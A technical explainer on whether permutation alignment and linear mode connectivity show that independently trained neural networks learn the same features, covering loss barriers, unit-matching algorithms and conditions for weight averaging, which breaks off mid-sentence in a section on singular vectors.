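# Permutation alignment as evidence that independently trained neural networks learn the same features

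## What is the claim, and what would count as the same feature?

Permutation alignment compares two neural networks of the same design by reordering the internal units of one to line up with those of the other. The reordering doesn't change the network's behaviour. The method is best known for its use in merging networks. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but if one of the two is aligned to the other first, the average often performs about as well as the originals. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that this is typical of networks trained in the standard way. Many readers have since inferred that separate training runs learn the same internal features. Whether that inference is justified depends largely on what "the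 same" means.

### Units, activations and features

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It processes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, in a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the unit's activation for that input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In convolutional networks, which are common for images, "unit" means a channel, which is one small filter applied at every position in the image.

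Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), works through the training examples in random batches, so two runs can differ in both their starting weights and the order of their data.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or a patch of fur. Sometimes a single unit tracks the property. In other cases a weighted sum of several units' activations tracks it, and researchers describe the feature as a direction in activation space. People don't specify the features by hand, so whether two training runs produce the same ones is an empirical question.

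### Why the order of the units is arbitrary

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first hidden unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2. The other has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 3. The network computes

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

so an input of 4 gives 8, and an input of −4 gives 12. Now swap the two units, letting each keep its own incoming and outgoing weight. The sum has the same two terms in the other order, and the outputs are still 8 and 12. (Swapping only the incoming weights would break the network: an input of 4 would then give 12.)

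The general version takes one line of algebra. Write a network with one hidden layer as $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$, and because $P^\top P$ is the identity,

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1) = f(x).$$

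Replacing $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, does not change the function the network computes. A general rotation in place of $P$ would change it, because it mixes the units before the nonlinearity.

A layer of $d$ units can be ordered in $d!$ ways, and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about $10^{3498}$ equivalent arrangements for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer, and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Only the random seed determines which arrangement a training run reaches.

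### The loss barrier

Unit order matters when averaging two networks' weights. The small network above and its swapped copy compute the same function, but averaging them weight by weight makes both incoming weights 0 and both outgoing weights 2.5, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Undoing the swap before averaging gives the original network.

The loss barrier measures this damage. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the full lists of weights of two networks and $L$ the loss. Entezari and colleagues define the barrier as

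$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from one network to the other, and $B$ is the largest amount by which the loss along that line exceeds the loss linearly interpolated between the two ends. For the small network and its swapped copy, with squared error averaged over the inputs 4 and −4, the barrier is 104, at the midpoint. An older definition, which Ainsworth and colleagues keep, subtracts the average of the two end losses instead. The two definitions agree when the end losses are equal. If one end has loss 0.1, the other has loss 0.3, and the loss climbs evenly between them, the barrier is 0.1 under the older definition and 0 under the newer one.

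Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. Without reordering their units, the barrier can be large. Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.90 in the error rate on the training images for pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The merged network does about as well as guessing among the ten classes.

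### The permutation conjecture

Robert Hecht-Nielsen noted the permutation symmetry in 1990, and *Convergent Learning* (2015) used it to ask how closely one network could be matched to another by reordering its units. By 2018 several groups had found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained networks even where the straight line between them crosses a barrier of higher loss. Entezari and colleagues then proposed that the barrier arises from differences in unit order. They conjectured that, given enough width, most SGD solutions belong to a set in which suitable reorderings remove the barrier between any two members. They called this conjecture bold, proved a version for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights, and trained more than 3,000 networks without refuting it, although their search could not find good permutations for deep networks. A year later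 Ainsworth and colleagues introduced faster matching methods and reported the first zero barrier between separately trained ResNets. Since then the claim has become more qualified. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates the weak claim that some permutation connects any given pair from the strong claim that one permutation per network connects a whole collection at once. The earlier experiments mostly tested pairs. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds, in a theoretical study of two-layer networks, that the barrier left after permutation follows a double descent, falling, rising and falling again as width increases. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that barriers in transformers often survive permutation, and considers a wider class of symmetries. *Progressive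 Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) cites the conjecture as background, along with the observation that activations in a merged network can lose much of their variance even after alignment.

### From averaging to features

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

1. After a suitable reordering of units, two separately trained networks are linearly mode connected.
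2. Averaging would damage the networks unless units at the same position did similar work.
3. So the two runs learned the same features.

The first premise has to be measured, and it is true of some networks and false or unproven for others. The argument depends mostly on the premise about averaging. That premise seems obvious in the two-unit network, where averaging mismatched units destroys what the network computes and averaging matched units preserves it. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) explains the intuition that if some permutation makes the two networks' weights nearly equal, the network halfway between them should produce nearly the same outputs as both, so the barrier should be low. This is reasonable, but the argument for shared features needs the converse, that a low barrier implies similar units, and a low barrier might have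 other causes.

The 2021 measurements already give some reason to doubt that a low barrier shows that two networks learned the same features. Entezari and colleagues found a barrier of under two percentage points, without any reordering, between networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Units in the same position in those networks had no particular reason to do similar work. MNIST is an easy task, and the same design on CIFAR-10 gave a barrier of 49 points, but the MNIST result is enough to show that averaging unaligned networks sometimes does little damage to performance.

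### Who has drawn the inference

Researchers who report connectivity results mostly limit their claims to loss. Entezari and colleagues conjecture that SGD solutions lie in one basin, a region of low loss, once differences in unit order are removed. To test this, they compared separately trained networks with an artificial set made by repeatedly shuffling the units of one trained network. Every network in the artificial set has exactly the same units, so taken literally as a model of trained networks, the set implies that they share all their features, a much stronger claim than the conjecture. The loss barriers in the two sets were strikingly similar across widths, depths and datasets, and the researchers took this as strong support for the conjecture. But they recommend the artificial set only as a useful simplification for studying loss, and they compared only barriers. For deep networks,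 the similarity is weak evidence because their search for permutations failed to lower the barrier in either set, even though a perfect permutation exists by construction in the artificial one.

Ainsworth and colleagues motivate pairing units by their activations with the intuition that "two models must learn similar features to accomplish the same task". They do not list this intuition among their findings. By the end of the paper, they suspect that the activations of two networks have some linear relationship that need not be a permutation.

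*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) uses the conjecture to predict what is inside a network. Suppose the training images are equally likely to appear mirrored or not. Then the mirror image of a trained network is an equally good solution, and by the conjecture some reordering of its channels should bring it close to the original. If the match were exact, every filter would either have its mirror image somewhere in the same layer or be its own mirror image. This prediction about features is derived from a statement about loss, and the derivation depends on the word "close". *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) also uses linear mode connectivity in a proof about when two networks' features count as equivalent.

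The claim appeals to researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks, because if networks converge on the same features, a finding about one may hold for the rest. In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of John Wentworth's research agenda on that idea, Erik, Leon and Lawrence write that researchers can often align internal representations, and count this as evidence that networks are "in some sense learning the same features of the world". They then give evidence against strong versions of the claim. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) states without such a hedge, in its survey of earlier work, that models converge on universal feature representations. It bases this on evidence other than averaging, and its own experiments found that very few features persisted between the models it studied.

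Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) test this inference directly in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They note that researchers had studied linear mode connectivity as a measure of how well units match across runs, and they conclude that it overstates the match. *Quintin's alignment papers roundup week 2*, a set of paper summaries on the forum LessWrong, instead interprets a low barrier as meaning that the two networks' internal codes interfere so little that both messages can pass through one channel at the same time. Two different codes can meet this condition.

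### Five senses of "the same"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "same", which is used in at least five ways. The list below orders them roughly from weakest to strongest. $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the activations of corresponding layers in networks A and B, with one row per unit and one column per input.

1. Same outputs: the networks give the same answers on some set of inputs. The choice of inputs matters, because large networks can behave alike on the training data and very differently elsewhere.
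2. Same subspace of activations: a linear map $M$ turns one layer's activations into the other's, $Z_A \approx MZ_B$, and another map leads back. Whatever a weighted sum can extract from one network, some weighted sum can extract from the other.
3. Same directions: for each feature that A represents along a direction, B has a direction that responds to the same inputs.
4. Same units: $Z_A \approx PZ_B$ for a permutation $P$, so that every unit in A has a twin in B.
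5. Same algorithm: the features also act on one another in the same way, and both networks reach their answers through the same intermediate steps.

Erik and colleagues' example of a rotating gear helps to separate the middle three. Suppose network A has one unit for the gear's speed and one for its temperature, while network B has one unit for their sum and one for their difference. Adding and subtracting B's units recovers speed and temperature, so the subspace is the same, but the units are different. Whether the directions are the same depends on how B's later layers use these units. If they recover speed and temperature, B has A's features in a rotated form, but if they use the sum and difference directly, B has features of its own.

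Different papers use different meanings from this list. *Convergent Learning* accepts either individually similar features or groups of features that span similar subspaces. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) defines universality as language models converging towards similar representations of concepts, while *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that implement similar algorithms. The two ends of the list are far apart. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* starts with two vision models that both answer "rabbit" for the same picture, and examines how much of the computation between picture and answer they shared. The order at the top of the list is not strict, since two networks could run the same algorithm on differently arranged units.

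Each kind of evidence about shared features bears on some of these senses and is blind to others.

| Evidence | What researchers compare | Sense it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Loss barrier after permutation | Loss of the merged networks and of the two originals | Same units, but only if the premise about averaging holds |
| Matched-unit correlation | Activations of paired units | Same units |
| CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotations | Overall geometry of a layer's activations | Same subspace, approximately |
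| Sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into learned directions | The directions found in each network | Same directions |
| Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Answers outside the training distribution | Same outputs, over a wider range |
| Circuit comparison | How features feed into one another | Same algorithm |

The loss barrier alone does not establish that two networks learn the same features, even in the weakest sense. It compares average losses, and two classifiers that each misclassify 5% of a test set may misclassify entirely different pictures.

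## How are the units of two networks matched?

The loss barrier after permutation depends on which permutation researchers find. They can't try every permutation because there are far too many, so they choose one by optimizing a measure of fit between the two networks. The choice of measure affects what they can infer about features from a successful match.

### The assignment problem

The oldest approach is to run both networks on the same inputs, record each unit's activations, and compute the correlation between each unit of network A and each unit of network B. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when one unit's activation is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Here is an invented example for a layer of three units.

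| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Matching pairs each unit of A with a different unit of B so that the sum of the pairs' correlations is as large as possible. This is the linear assignment problem. A greedy solution takes the highest correlation first and pairs A1 with B1 (0.90). Of the remaining units, A3 and B3 correlate best (0.40), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.20), for a total of 1.50. But A1 also correlates strongly with B2, while A2 correlates strongly only with B1. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05, the highest total of the six possible pairings.

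A layer of 512 units has too many pairings to list, but a pairing can be proved optimal without listing them. We can assign the numbers 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40 to the three rows of the table, and 0.10, 0 and 0 to the three columns, so that no correlation exceeds the sum of its row and column numbers. Since a pairing uses every row and every column exactly once, its total cannot exceed the sum of all six numbers, 2.05, so any pairing that reaches 2.05 is optimal. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds an optimal pairing in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of units. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) used it in *REPAIR* to maximize the summed correlation, an objective they took from *Convergent Learning*.

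No unit in B closely resembles A3. Its highest correlation is 0.40, with B3, whose activation accounts for only 16% of the variance in A3's. A3 still gets a partner because a permutation must include every unit. *Convergent Learning* also tried a looser rule that lets several units of one network share a partner in the other. Under that rule, A1 and A2 would both be matched to B1, but the result would no longer be a reordering of B. The paper suggests that a unit might lack a counterpart if, for example, one network uses six filters to cover the variation in human faces and the other uses five.

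The average correlation over the pairs is the matched-unit correlation,

$$\bar r = \max_{P}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{corr}\big(a_i,\, b_{P(i)}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer, and $a_i$ and $b_{P(i)}$ are the activations of a unit in A and its partner in B. In the example it is 2.05 / 3, or about 0.68. The average hides the difference between two good pairs and a poor one. It also needs a baseline. Pairing the units of this table at random would give 0.42 on average, and because the search picks the highest total available, it would find a positive value even in a table of pure noise. Jordan and colleagues give about 0.4 as typical for aligned units in practice, so a pair like A3 and B3 is nothing unusual.

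### Matching activations

*Git Re-Basin* compared three ways of choosing the permutation. Its activation matching is close to the procedure above, but it minimizes squared differences instead of maximizing correlations. With $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ again as the two networks' activations in one layer, it solves

$$P_\ell = \arg\min_{P}\ \lVert Z_A - P Z_B\rVert^2 = \arg\max_{P}\ \langle P,\ Z_A Z_B^{\top}\rangle,$$

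where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The two forms agree because reordering $Z_B$ doesn't change its overall size, so only the cross term in the expanded square depends on $P$. The matrix $Z_A Z_B^{\top}$ takes the place of the correlation table. It gives more weight to units with large activations, but Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching by correlation worked equally well.

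Once every layer has its permutation, B's weight matrix $W_\ell^B$ becomes $P_\ell W_\ell^B P_{\ell-1}^{\top}$, which puts its rows in the new order of layer $\ell$ and its columns in the new order of the layer below. Matching each layer is a separate assignment problem, so the search finds the exact optimum. It takes a single pass through the training data, and often less.

### Matching weights

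Weight matching uses no data at all. The idea is that two units with nearly the same incoming weights compute nearly the same thing. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings the full lists of weights as close together as possible:

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \lVert\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2 = \arg\max_{\{P_\ell\}}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\langle W_\ell^{A},\ P_\ell W_\ell^{B}P_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big\rangle .$$

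Here $L$ is the number of weight matrices, and $P_0$ and $P_L$ leave the inputs and outputs in place.

With one hidden layer, there is only one unknown permutation, and finding it is an ordinary assignment problem. With two, the term for the middle weight matrix contains both unknown permutations. Each unit in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each unit in the first, so comparing second-layer units across the two networks requires knowing which first-layer units correspond. Matching the first layer depends in turn on its outgoing weights, and therefore on the order of the second layer. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the joint problem is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, which is also NP-hard and in which a single permutation must reorder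 both the rows and the columns of a matrix. They add a large multiple of the identity to one of that problem's two matrices and subtract it from the other. This forces the two permutations in weight matching to coincide, so any method that solved weight matching would also solve the quadratic assignment problem.

They settle for an approximation that handles one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
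2. Take a hidden layer $\ell$, hold the order of all other layers fixed, and compute the table $W_\ell^{A}P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^{B})^{\top}+(W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\top}P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^{B}$. Each entry measures how well a unit of A and a unit of B agree in their incoming and outgoing weights, given the current order of the neighbouring layers.
3. Solve the assignment problem for that table exactly, and reorder the layer.
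4. Visit the other hidden layers in random order, and repeat the sweep until nothing changes.

Every change raises the total, and there are finitely many permutations, so the procedure must stop. The solution it stops at may not be the best one, even though no change to a single layer can improve it. The procedure takes 3 seconds for a small network and 33 seconds for a ResNet50. In a handful of trials on a network and a randomly shuffled copy of it, the procedure recovered the exact shuffle in three or four sweeps.

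Two separately trained networks are harder to match. In *$C^2M^3$*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) found that the merged network's accuracy can vary by up to 10% depending only on the random order in which the matching algorithm visits the layers. Their method instead updates all layers together, moving gradually through weighted averages of permutations. For pairs of networks, it reaches similar accuracy to the earlier algorithm and gives the same result every time.

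### Learning the permutation through the loss

The third method optimizes what the other two only hope to improve, the loss of the merged network:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathcal L\Big(\tfrac12\big(\theta_A+\pi(\theta_B)\big)\Big).$$

Training normally lowers a loss by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce it fastest. Permutations don't allow small changes, since two units either swap places or don't. Ainsworth and colleagues handle this with a straight-through estimator. They keep an auxiliary set of weights, free to take any value and initially equal to $\theta_A$. At each step they use the weight-matching algorithm to find the reordering of B closest to the auxiliary weights, average that reordered B with A, and measure the loss of the result on training data. They then update the auxiliary weights using a gradient computed as if the jump from those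 weights to the reordered B had not happened. Over many steps the auxiliary weights move towards a region whose nearest reordering of B merges well with A. This method gave the lowest barriers of the three by a fairly small margin, but took by far the most computation.

### What *Git Re-Basin* connected

On MNIST, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. On CIFAR-10, neither ResNet20 nor VGG-16, another image classifier, was linearly mode connected after weight matching at the standard width. The barrier fell as the networks got wider and reached zero for large ResNet20s, the widest of which had 32 times the usual number of channels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Ainsworth and colleagues used ResNet50 at its standard width. Matching lowered the barrier by 67%, and the merged network classified 51.01% of images correctly, compared with about 77%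 for a single ResNet50. When they stopped the weight-matching algorithm after one sweep, the merged network classified only about 7% correctly.

The zero barrier on CIFAR-10 also depended on the type of normalization layer, which rescales activations. *Git Re-Basin* used LayerNorm instead of the usual BatchNorm. Jordan and colleagues aligned ResNet20s of both types at eight times the standard width. The merged network classified 90.3% of test images correctly with LayerNorm and 32.3% with BatchNorm. Correcting the merged network's activation statistics raised both figures above 93%. A high barrier can therefore result from averaging the weights, even when the units are matched well enough.

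These results date from 2022. With the same kind of correction, Jordan and colleagues got 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet from merged ResNet50s, and 64.2% at double width. *PLeaS* (2024) improved on *Git Re-Basin* by more than nine points at the original size. It came within two points of a single network by leaving some units unmerged, which made the merged network 1.4 times the original size. Width still matters, and *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) reports no zero barrier for ResNets up to eight times the standard width. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to networks that send each input through only some of their parts.

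For transformers, the design behind current language models, permutations alone do little. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured a barrier of 6.28 between two language models with 160 million parameters each. Permuting units by weight matching reduced it only to 6.04, while learning rotations and related transformations by minimizing the loss reduced it to 0.18. Barriers stayed low for models of the same family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but the barrier was much higher between two 7-billion-parameter models from another family.

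### Two networks that no reordering connects

*Git Re-Basin* also contains a counterexample to the idea that all good solutions lie in a single basin. The task is to classify points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, as positive when $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. Both networks have two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and Ainsworth and colleagues set the weights by hand. On the square, both networks compute exactly the same function,

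$$f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

and predict "positive" when it is at least zero. They differ in where they do the work. Network A tests $x_2$ in its first layer and passes $x_1$ along unchanged, apart from a flipped sign and a constant, for the second layer to test. Network B does it the other way round.

None of the four ways to order B's units removes the barrier. With the units as written, the first-layer weights of A and B are exact opposites, so averaging cancels them. The merged network then outputs "negative" for every input, which is wrong for a quarter of the square. Merging at the midpoint under each of the other three orderings also gives a network that misclassifies a quarter of the square.

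Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that linear mode connectivity is a product of training and not of the architecture. SGD didn't produce these networks, so the example doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only SGD solutions. But it does show that two networks can share every unit in a layer and still have a barrier that no permutation removes. In the second hidden layer, A and B have identical activations, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$, so a matched-unit correlation there would be 1.

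### When the search fails

A search that finds no good permutation doesn't show that none exists. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that networks of realistic size have so many permutations that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for them. In some cases where a search failed, a good permutation was found another way. Ainsworth and colleagues could find no connectivity early in training, but *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) took the permutation that aligned two trained networks, applied it to the same networks before training, and found that averaging them gave accuracy well above chance. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* applied the permutation from the end of training to networks at every stage of training, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. That permutation brought the barrier down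 to between 3 and 8 percentage points at every stage, whereas weight matching on the partly trained networks failed until about the 80th pass through the data.

Other failures may come from the networks themselves. *Git Re-Basin* lists VGG networks trained on MNIST among its known failures, and *Vanishing Feature* (2024) attributes this to a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that was too small. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the merged networks. This is probably because small steps leave each network close to its own random starting point, where a good permutation may be hard to find or may not exist. Measuring the barrier doesn't show which is the case.

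### What a successful match says about features

Activation matching comes closest to testing whether two networks have the same units, because it pairs units that respond alike to the same inputs. But units can respond alike without tracking the same property. If nearly every cow in a dataset stands on grass, a unit for cows and a unit for grass will correlate strongly. The method also always returns a pairing, so the strength of the evidence depends on how highly the matched units correlate.

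Weight matching pairs units with similar connections, and the largest weights have the most influence on the result. *Simultaneous linear connectivity* found that deleting the smallest weights beforehand didn't harm the method, but deleting weights at random did. The method is also sensitive to irrelevant differences. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, for example, changes the distance between the two networks' weights but not the network's function or the unit's correlations. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* found that matching reduced this distance by only about 7% for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and by about 20% for a small network on MNIST, even though the barriers were low. So, at least for these networks, averaging must work for some reason other than the reordered networks being nearly equal. The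 paper's explanation is that the permutation lines up the few directions in each layer that matter most to the output.

A search through the loss selects a matching only by how well the merged network performs. The same paper reports results for a later version of this method on ResNet20. The average barrier was 0.12, against 0.17 for weight matching, but the distance between the two networks' weights hadn't shrunk at all. A low barrier reached this way is poor evidence that paired units have the same function, since the search doesn't select for that.

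Matching can also be checked with three networks. If every unit had one true counterpart in every other network, matching A to B, B to C and C back to A should return each unit to its original position. Crisostomi and colleagues tried this with *Git Re-Basin*'s weight matching. The units came back in a different order, and there was a loss barrier between the reordered network and the original. Search error may explain part of this, since the algorithm's results vary considerably from run to run. But the same thing would happen if many units, like A3 in the table, had no real counterpart and the algorithm paired them with whichever units were left.

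## Why does averaging two aligned networks preserve accuracy?

Averaging the outputs of two good classifiers rarely reduces accuracy. If both give the correct class the highest score, so does the average of their scores. Averaging their weights is a different operation, because every layer multiplies its weights by activations that depend on the weights in earlier layers. The merged network keeps its accuracy if its outputs are close to the average of the two networks' outputs, and this can happen even when the two networks' units differ.

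### The four terms of a merged layer

Take one layer from each network, after reordering B's units to match A's. Write $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the layer's weights, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the activations that arrive from the layer below on a given input. Suppose that up to this point the merged network has computed the average of the two networks' activations. Its next layer multiplies the average weights by the average activations:

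$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{z_A+z_B}{2}=\frac14\big(W_Az_A+W_Bz_B+W_Az_B+W_Bz_A\big).$$

The biases are left out of the formula because they just average. In the first two terms, each network's weights act on its own activations. The last two are cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. Neither network computes these by itself, so training does nothing to make them useful.

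Averaging the two layers' outputs would give $(W_Az_A+W_Bz_B)/2$. Subtracting the merged layer's result from this leaves

$$\frac{W_Az_A+W_Bz_B}{2}-\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}\cdot\frac{z_A+z_B}{2}=\frac14\,(W_A-W_B)(z_A-z_B).$$

The merged layer matches the average exactly when $(W_A-W_B)(z_A-z_B)=0$. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2023) calls this condition commutativity. It means the two networks could swap activations without changing the sum of their outputs.

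The condition holds when the networks have identical weights or identical activations, but it can also hold when both differ. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, with weights (1, 2) in A and (1, 5) in B, and the incoming activations are (3, 1) in A and (4, 1) in B. The outputs are 5 and 9, which average 7. The merged unit has weights (1, 3.5) and receives (3.5, 1), so it also outputs 7. The averages match because the networks differ only in the weight of the second input and the activation of the first, so these differences never multiply each other. If B's activations were (3, 3) instead, the second input would differ in both weight and activation. The outputs would be 5 and 18, which average 11.5, but the merged unit would output 10.

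### From one layer to the whole network

ReLU comes next, and it can also spoil the average. If a unit's weighted sum is 4 in A and −2 in B, the merged sum is 1, and ReLU leaves it at 1. The two original activations are 4 and 0, which average 2. The discrepancy disappears if the two sums have the same sign. Zhou and colleagues' other condition, weak additivity, requires that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha \tilde z_A+(1-\alpha)\tilde z_B\big)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde z_A)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde z_B)$$

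for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $\tilde z_A$ and $\tilde z_B$ are the sums before ReLU.

Together, the two conditions make the merged network's activations equal the average of the two networks' activations in every layer. Both networks receive the same input, so commutativity holds in the first layer. If the activations match the average in one layer, commutativity makes the sums in the next layer match it too, and weak additivity preserves this after ReLU. The argument also works for unequal weightings, with $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in place of ¼.

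The resulting property is called layerwise linear feature connectivity. Writing $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ for the activations of layer $\ell$ in a network with weights $\theta$, it requires that for every layer and every $\alpha$ there is a positive number $c$ with

$$c\,f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)=\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

At the output layer, this property limits the merged network's errors. When both originals classify an example correctly, the correct class has the highest score in each, so it also has the highest score in any weighted average of the two. The factor $c$ rescales all the scores equally, so it doesn't change their order. The merged network can therefore misclassify an example only if at least one original does. If each original misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, the merged network misclassifies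 at most $2\varepsilon$. This guarantee is strong for two networks with 2% error, where it allows at most 4%, but weak for two ResNet50s with 23% error on ImageNet, where it allows 46%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the property on two kinds of linearly connected pairs. Some were separately trained networks after permutation. Others came from "spawning", which means training one network briefly, copying it, and finishing the copies on differently ordered data. In nearly every layer, the merged network's activations pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the originals' activations, and $c$ was usually close to 1. The match was much worse for pairs that weren't linearly connected. The separately trained pairs included small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet20 at 32 times the standard width. Zhou and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet50 only on spawned pairs.

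This property means only that, inside the network, the merged model averages whatever the two originals compute. It doesn't show that the originals share features. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the originals' activations were already the same and found clear differences between them. A merged network of this kind behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, and the members of an ensemble can work differently.

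Weak additivity comes closer to a claim about individual units. It holds for a pair of units only if their input sums never have opposite signs, so both units must switch on for the same inputs. Units that correlate at 0.4, the typical figure from Jordan and colleagues, can't meet this condition exactly. If their sums were normally distributed around zero, they would have opposite signs on about 37% of inputs. Zhou and colleagues measured only small violations in connected pairs of networks, but their measure squares the discrepancy, so a 10% error appears as about 0.01.

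They also fed the output of one network's lower layers directly into the other's upper layers. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the combined networks misclassified between 6.9% and 11.8% of images, depending on where they were joined, compared with about 7% for the original networks. Each pair was spawned from a common start, though, which may explain why one network's upper layers could use the other's activations.

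### Networks that merge well but stay far apart

Zhou and colleagues proposed a simple explanation, based on commutativity, for why matching works. Weight matching shrinks $W_A-W_B$, activation matching shrinks $z_A-z_B$, and the product of these differences shrinks when either one does. The small reductions in distance reported above are evidence against the part about weights, which *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* tested further. If two networks were close together, the slope and curvature of the loss at each would predict the loss halfway between them. The table compares this prediction with the measured barrier at the midpoint.

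| Network and data | Reduction in distance | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Small network, MNIST | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

A negative barrier means the merged network has a lower loss than the originals. Except on MNIST, the prediction is far too high, so the matched networks are still too far apart for it to be accurate. The barriers on CIFAR-10 are low, but both architectures were wider than standard, by factors of 4 and 16, and the experiment also corrected the merged networks' BatchNorm statistics. In a separate set of merges from the same paper, VGG11 lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy even though its average loss barrier was below 0.1.

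### Singular vectors

The paper's explanation uses singular vectors, which describe what a weight matrix does to its input. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 4), which is four times as long, and (1, −1) to (2, −2), which is twice as long. Any other input is a weighted sum of these two, and the matrix scales each part separately.

Every matrix can be broken down in a similar way. It has a set of perpendicular input directions $v_i$, a set of perpendicular output directions $u_i$, and a strength $s_i$ for each pair, such that

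$$Wz=\sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot z)\,u_i .$$

The matrix multiplies the input's component along each right singular vector $v_i$ by the singular value $s_i$, and outputs the result along the left singular vector $u_i$. A singular vector is a direction across a layer's units, and it usually doesn't correspond to any single unit. In the example, each singular vector involves both units equally.

Reordering a network's units reorders the entries of its singular vectors but leaves the singular values alone. The paper shows that weight matching is equivalent to maximizing

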